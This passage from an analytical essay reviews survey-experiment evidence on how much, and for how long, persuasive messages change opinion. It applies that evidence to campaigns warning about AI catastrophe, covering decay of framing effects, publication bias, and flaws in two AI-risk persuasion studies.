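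Part of the gap probably comes from what the experiments compared. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) describes a study in which support for hog farm regulation was 24.1 percentage points higher after a story in favour of regulation than after a story against it. If the two stories were equally persuasive, each changed its readers' support by about 12 points. Most people also know little about hog farms, so they have few settled opinions for a story to overcome.

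Amsalem and Zoizner found much weaker effects in conditions closer to a real campaign. The effects were small when people read competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible. Bechtel and colleagues ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. According to the summary in *Framing Effects*, messages on either side reinforced voters' existing party attachments.

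### From a survey to a campaign

Researchers pay survey participants to read a message, but most people who receive a leaflet or an email outside a survey ignore it. If a message raises concern by 0.08 standard deviations among its readers and one recipient in five reads it, the average effect across all recipients is 0.016. Coppock et al. (2020) note that recent work on campaign advertisements has focused on how small their effects are and how quickly they fade.

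A message with a small effect can still be worth paying for if it is cheap. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five newspaper opinion pieces on subjects such as a flat tax and the Amtrak railway. Support for the writer's position rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers estimated that an opinion piece costs 50 cents to $3 per mind changed, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The estimate assumes that people who come across an article in a newspaper respond much like people who read it for a study.

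These are large effects, but an opinion piece is a full argument, and few participants would have heard much about Amtrak's finances beforehand. The pieces also changed opinion mainly on their own subjects. In an elite sample of 2,181 people, only one of 12 effects on other subjects was statistically significant. The subjects had little to do with one another, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a good article about chatbots and children would make people worry about extinction.

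Attention doesn't fully explain who changed their minds. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the elite sample and 0.52 among 3,571 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of corrections to the paper. On average, the elite readers spent about 17 seconds less on the articles than the Mechanical Turk readers did. But they spent about 31 seconds more on the piece about veterans, which had no significant effect on the main measure of their opinion.

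### How quickly the effect fades

Coppock ran 18 experiments in which participants answered the same questions right after reading a message and again about ten days later. On average, about half of the effect remained. Fourteen of the experiments repeated other researchers' work, and Coppock chose seven of those partly because their immediate effects had been large. So the average may not hold for a message with a small immediate effect.

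To explain why some effects last longer than others, Coppock treats an attitude as a sum:

attitude = (weight × consideration) + (weight × consideration) + …

A person's considerations about AI might include the value of new medicines and the danger of losing control. A frame increases the weight of one of these considerations, whereas new information adds another. In Coppock's invented example, a frame raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.8, but ten days later it has dropped to 0.6, so a third of the effect remains. New information adds a consideration with a weight of 0.3, which drops to 0.2, so two-thirds of the effect remains.

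The 18 experiments strongly supported the prediction that the effects of information last longer than the effects of framing. This suggests that the effect of a message will fade sooner if it only rewords a known risk as near, for example by replacing "everyone" with "everyone in Leeds". The effect of an account of the Hugging Face attack should last longer among people who had never heard of it, because it gives them a new fact.

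The table shows how much of the effect remained in several studies. The first five rows are calculated from results that Coppock reports from earlier research.

| Message | Time since reading | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| News presenting EU enlargement as political strategy | 1 week | 5% |
| Article linking a bill to special interests | 10 days | 58% |
| Economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the EU | 1 week | 123% |
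| The same message | 2 weeks | 74% |
| Stories for and against regulating hog farms | 3 weeks | 105% |
| Coppock's 18 experiments, on average | 10 days | About 50% |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 days | About 50% |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | Little change from day 10 |

Shares above 100% mostly reflect chance error, since a message rarely becomes more persuasive after people stop reading it. Dropout adds more error. Only about half of the participants in the special-interests study came back, and the later estimate was not significantly different from either zero or the original effect, so the data are consistent with the effect having either vanished or lasted.

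The effect of the opinion pieces didn't fade at a constant rate. About half of it remained after 30 days, whereas only an eighth would have remained if it had halved every ten days. Perhaps some people were only repeating what they had just read, while others had learned something and remembered it.

Some people may also stay persuaded longer than others. Coppock cites Chong and Druckman (2010), who looked at whether people form opinions from memory or habitually evaluate things. Someone who decides while reading that AI is dangerous can keep that conclusion after forgetting the argument, but someone who forms an opinion only when a pollster asks has to remember the argument.

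### How small studies produce large results

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 2,450 people per group. If half of the effect fades, detecting the remaining 0.04 takes about 9,800. Many of the early experiments on distance had fewer than 50 people per group. Suppose 100 research teams, each with 50 people per group, test a message whose true effect is 0.08. About six teams will find a significant effect in the expected direction, and their estimates will average about 0.48, six times the true effect.

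This happens without any cheating if journals publish only the results of the six teams with lucky samples. With 2,450 people per group, about 80 of the 100 teams would find the effect, and their estimates would average about 0.09.

Researchers do seem to leave null results unreported. Franco and colleagues studied a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists and, according to Coppock, found that researchers were far less likely to write up null results than others. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that null results on climate framing also go unreported. They closely copied the messages about community and economic benefits used by Bain and colleagues (2012) but failed to reproduce the results.

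The framing average of half a standard deviation could be too high for the same reason.

### Two large results on AI

Two studies of warnings about AI catastrophe seem to show much bigger effects than this. One is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among 89 attendees at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, an author of the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with a moderator who raised counterarguments. Soares and the moderator wrote the paper.

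The median rose 20 points, from 50% to 70%, partly because of the answer options. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median therefore couldn't fall between 50% and 70%, and in a group of 89, one person changing range can be enough to move it from one to the other. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees gave the same answer before and after.

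About 180 people attended, and 40 answered the first survey but not the second. If some of those 40 left early because the talk annoyed them, the results would overstate how much it persuaded the audience as a whole. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

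An hour of argument may well have changed some minds, but without a control group nobody can tell how many. Organisers of a popular talk could fix this by allocating seats by lottery and surveying everyone who applied. Applicants who missed out would also have wanted to attend, so they would make a fair comparison group.

The other result comes from a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, which took three minutes to read on average. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned.

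Every participant read a warning, so there was no control group, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family. A bigger problem is that Wilson asked people how the text had affected them instead of measuring their concern before and after. Someone whose opinion hasn't changed may still say "more concerned" after reading an alarming article, because it seems the polite or sensible answer.

Wilson also cites an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a "moderate" effect on concern. But in this analysis f measures how much the four texts differed in their effect, not how much they changed concern overall. The differences weren't statistically significant, and in a sample this small, four equally effective texts would typically produce an f of about 0.17 by chance.

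Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about catastrophe are a better guide because they had a control group. The headlines had an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the headlines would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen non-reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the headlines had no effect. The effect is real, but far smaller than a campaigner would expect from Wilson's 79% alone.

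### Whether anyone has followed up on AI warnings

No published experiment on warnings of AI catastrophe seems to have questioned people again days or weeks later. The closest experiment, by Battiston and colleagues, was about AI and jobs, and it found no detectable effect on demand for political intervention after two months.

This doesn't show that the effect had gone, because the follow-up would probably have missed it even if most of it had lasted. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 people the second time, or about 750 for each version if they were evenly spread. If about half of the control group wanted intervention, a simple comparison between two groups of that size could usually detect only a gap of at least about 7 percentage points. The pessimistic statement had raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points at the start.

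A follow-up that could detect a small effect would be expensive for a student running a pilot study, though not for a campaign that plans to spend millions on messages. Wilson paid about $1.57 per person on Prolific. At that rate, comparing two groups of 2,450 right after they read a message would cost about $7,700. Detecting an effect of 0.04 ten days later would take 19,600 people in the second survey. If 62% of participants came back, as in the elite sample for the opinion pieces, researchers would have to recruit about 31,500, and the two surveys together would cost around $80,000. Asking participants about their concern before they read the message could reduce the cost a good deal.

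### Repetition, conversation and events

Campaigners can reply that nobody relies on a single paragraph. Real campaigns repeat their message, use messengers the audience trusts and get friends talking, and events sometimes help them.

Repeating a message has the best evidence for making its effect last. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people saw either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and answered questions for up to ten weeks. A week after the messages ended, 83% of the effect remained among people who had seen three, compared with 32% among those who had seen one.

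Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect lasted longer. After eight weeks that advantage had disappeared, with 6% to 8% of people still persuaded in either case. If a message raises concern by 0.08 standard deviations, repeating it would preserve about 0.07 for a week instead of 0.03. Repetition therefore seems most useful shortly before a vote or a decision.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) also examined whether effects build up over several messages, using articles and video clips from partisan media. The effect of a single short item could last up to a week. The results suggest that an experiment would struggle to detect any extra effect from several items, so it is possible but unproven that effects build up slowly over years of exposure.

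There is less evidence on trusted messengers. In Golin and Rauh's study, workers reacted similarly to a risk figure whether it came from economists or from people like themselves. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals more than conservatives, so a messenger who persuades one audience may have little effect on another.

Amsalem and Nir (2019) combined 134 studies of 412,933 people and found that talking about politics increases political knowledge. They didn't measure concern, and knowledge may not raise it, since the most scientifically literate Americans were not the most worried about climate change. But a friend, unlike a leaflet, can answer a person's particular objection. A fair test of whether conversation raises concern would randomly assign people to discuss AI risk, read the same arguments alone or discuss something else.

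Real events could do more than any of these, because news coverage repeats the story for weeks, many sources confirm it and people talk about it. An event also provides new information, the kind of message whose effect lasted longest in Coppock's experiments. A poll already under way when the next incident becomes public could measure its effect better than the polls after the Hugging Face attack did, because people who answered the day before should be much like those who answered the day after. Questioning both groups again a month later would show how much of the difference had lasted.
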